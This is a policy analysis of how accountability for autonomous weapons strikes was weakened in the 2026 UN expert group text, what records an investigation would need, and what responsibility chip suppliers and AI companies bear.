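The accountability section of the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS stated that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and that people remain responsible for their decisions across a weapon's life cycle. States would have to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command. They should also provide written guidance, training and interfaces that operators can understand. Another clause required "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that might have broken humanitarian law.

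In September 2026, Russia wanted to delete that last clause, which it considered an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Pakistan answered that each state could choose its own institutions and procedures, and that customary law already requires credible allegations of serious violations to be investigated. The chair had meanwhile clarified that the clause covered only a state's own use of the weapons. On 3 September he shortened it to what he called the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters", the transcript shows.

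The summer draft required the operation of these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Roughly, a strike is traceable if investigators can reconstruct which settings, data and decisions led to it, and explainable if people can understand why the software treated an object as a target. Russia objected that the terms were unclear. Pakistan called the four requirements "load-bearing", arguing that nobody can establish accountability after a strike without traceability and explainability. The ICRC wanted to keep them because it links them to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also urged states to preserve them, among other points.

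The chair's 3 September version still contained the paragraph, with added explanations. The adopted text uses none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It also drops the references to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes that weakened the text.

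The adopted elements still contain measures on responsibility and accountability, as the chair told the preparatory meeting, but they leave out the requirement that would produce much of the evidence. Türkiye also stated that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Even if a state accepts its duty to investigate, a company could therefore refuse to explain to the investigator how its software works.

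### What records an investigation needs

To investigate the radar strike, somebody would need:

- the pictures of the yard that the commander saw, and when the crew took them
- the collateral damage estimate and the name of whoever approved the attack
- the software version, target profile, confidence threshold and mission limits on the drone
- test results, known faults and reports of earlier incidents
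- a log of the radio link, including its delay
- what the sensors detected in the last seconds, how the software scored it, and whether an abort rule responded
- the damage assessment, and any new approval for a second strike

The first four items exist before launch, so an army cannot blame jamming or the explosion for losing them. They are enough to judge most of the commander's decisions. The explosion usually destroys the sensor record, although a protected memory unit might survive, as flight recorders often survive crashes. But the enemy could recover the unit, which gives armies a reason to encrypt it or leave it out.

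Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, stresses that the Zaporizhzhia investigators were lucky that the code in the wreckage was still readable. But the wreckage, which Ukraine holds, is only part of the evidence. Any record of who chose the petrol station, and what they believed about it, is presumably in Russia.

Records can also mislead. In 2023 Palantir advertised a military platform for language models that would keep a secure digital record of what operators and the AI did. Devitt found no public explanation of how operators could check the model's output, and concluded that the marketing put responsibility back on the operators. A log showing that an officer pressed "approve" is weak evidence of judgement unless it also shows what was on the screen and how long the officer had to look at it.

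### Chip makers and AI companies

A company that sells a general-purpose chip has little control over its use in drones. Ruberry notes, for example, that the type of Nvidia module used in the Zaporizhzhia drone is available on resale markets. Under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is normally liable only if they did so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and no public evidence suggests that purpose here.

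Suppliers can still be guilty if they know enough about how their goods will be used. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling chemicals to Saddam Hussein's government, which turned them into mustard gas. He dealt with the buyer directly and knew what the chemicals were for. A chip maker whose product passes through several resellers is in a very different position, unless its staff learn where the chips are going and keep supplying the same distributor.

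Civil courts may require less. In December 2025, Ukrainian victims of earlier attacks sued Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas, alleging that the companies negligently failed to keep their chips out of Russian weapons. To win, claimants must show that reasonable checks would have stopped the particular sale, which is difficult when a smuggler could have bought the same part elsewhere.

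A moral duty to take reasonable care is easier to defend. Under the UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should look for harm linked to their products and use whatever influence they have to reduce it. A chip maker can check its distributors, trace serial numbers that investigators find in wreckage, and cut off sellers whose parts keep turning up there. Even if Nvidia cannot follow every resale, it could ask which authorised seller first handled a recovered module.

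AI companies may have more control, depending on how they supply their models. Castellanos-Jankiewicz links to a September 2026 Guardian report, headlined with the AI company Anthropic's statement that Russian developers had used AI to build software for kamikaze drones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for such use, close the account and preserve the evidence. A company that releases a model for anyone to download can't do any of this afterwards, so its main decision comes before release. A company that trains target-recognition software for an army is more directly involved in the strike, and should at least disclose the software's error rates and the conditions in which it hasn't been tested.

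Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the Geneva text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. According to the United Nations transcript, Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not address transfers of the technology or the risk that it would end up with the wrong users. Governments can act without waiting for a treaty by making export licences conditional on checks of the final buyer and requiring sellers to answer investigators who present a serial number.
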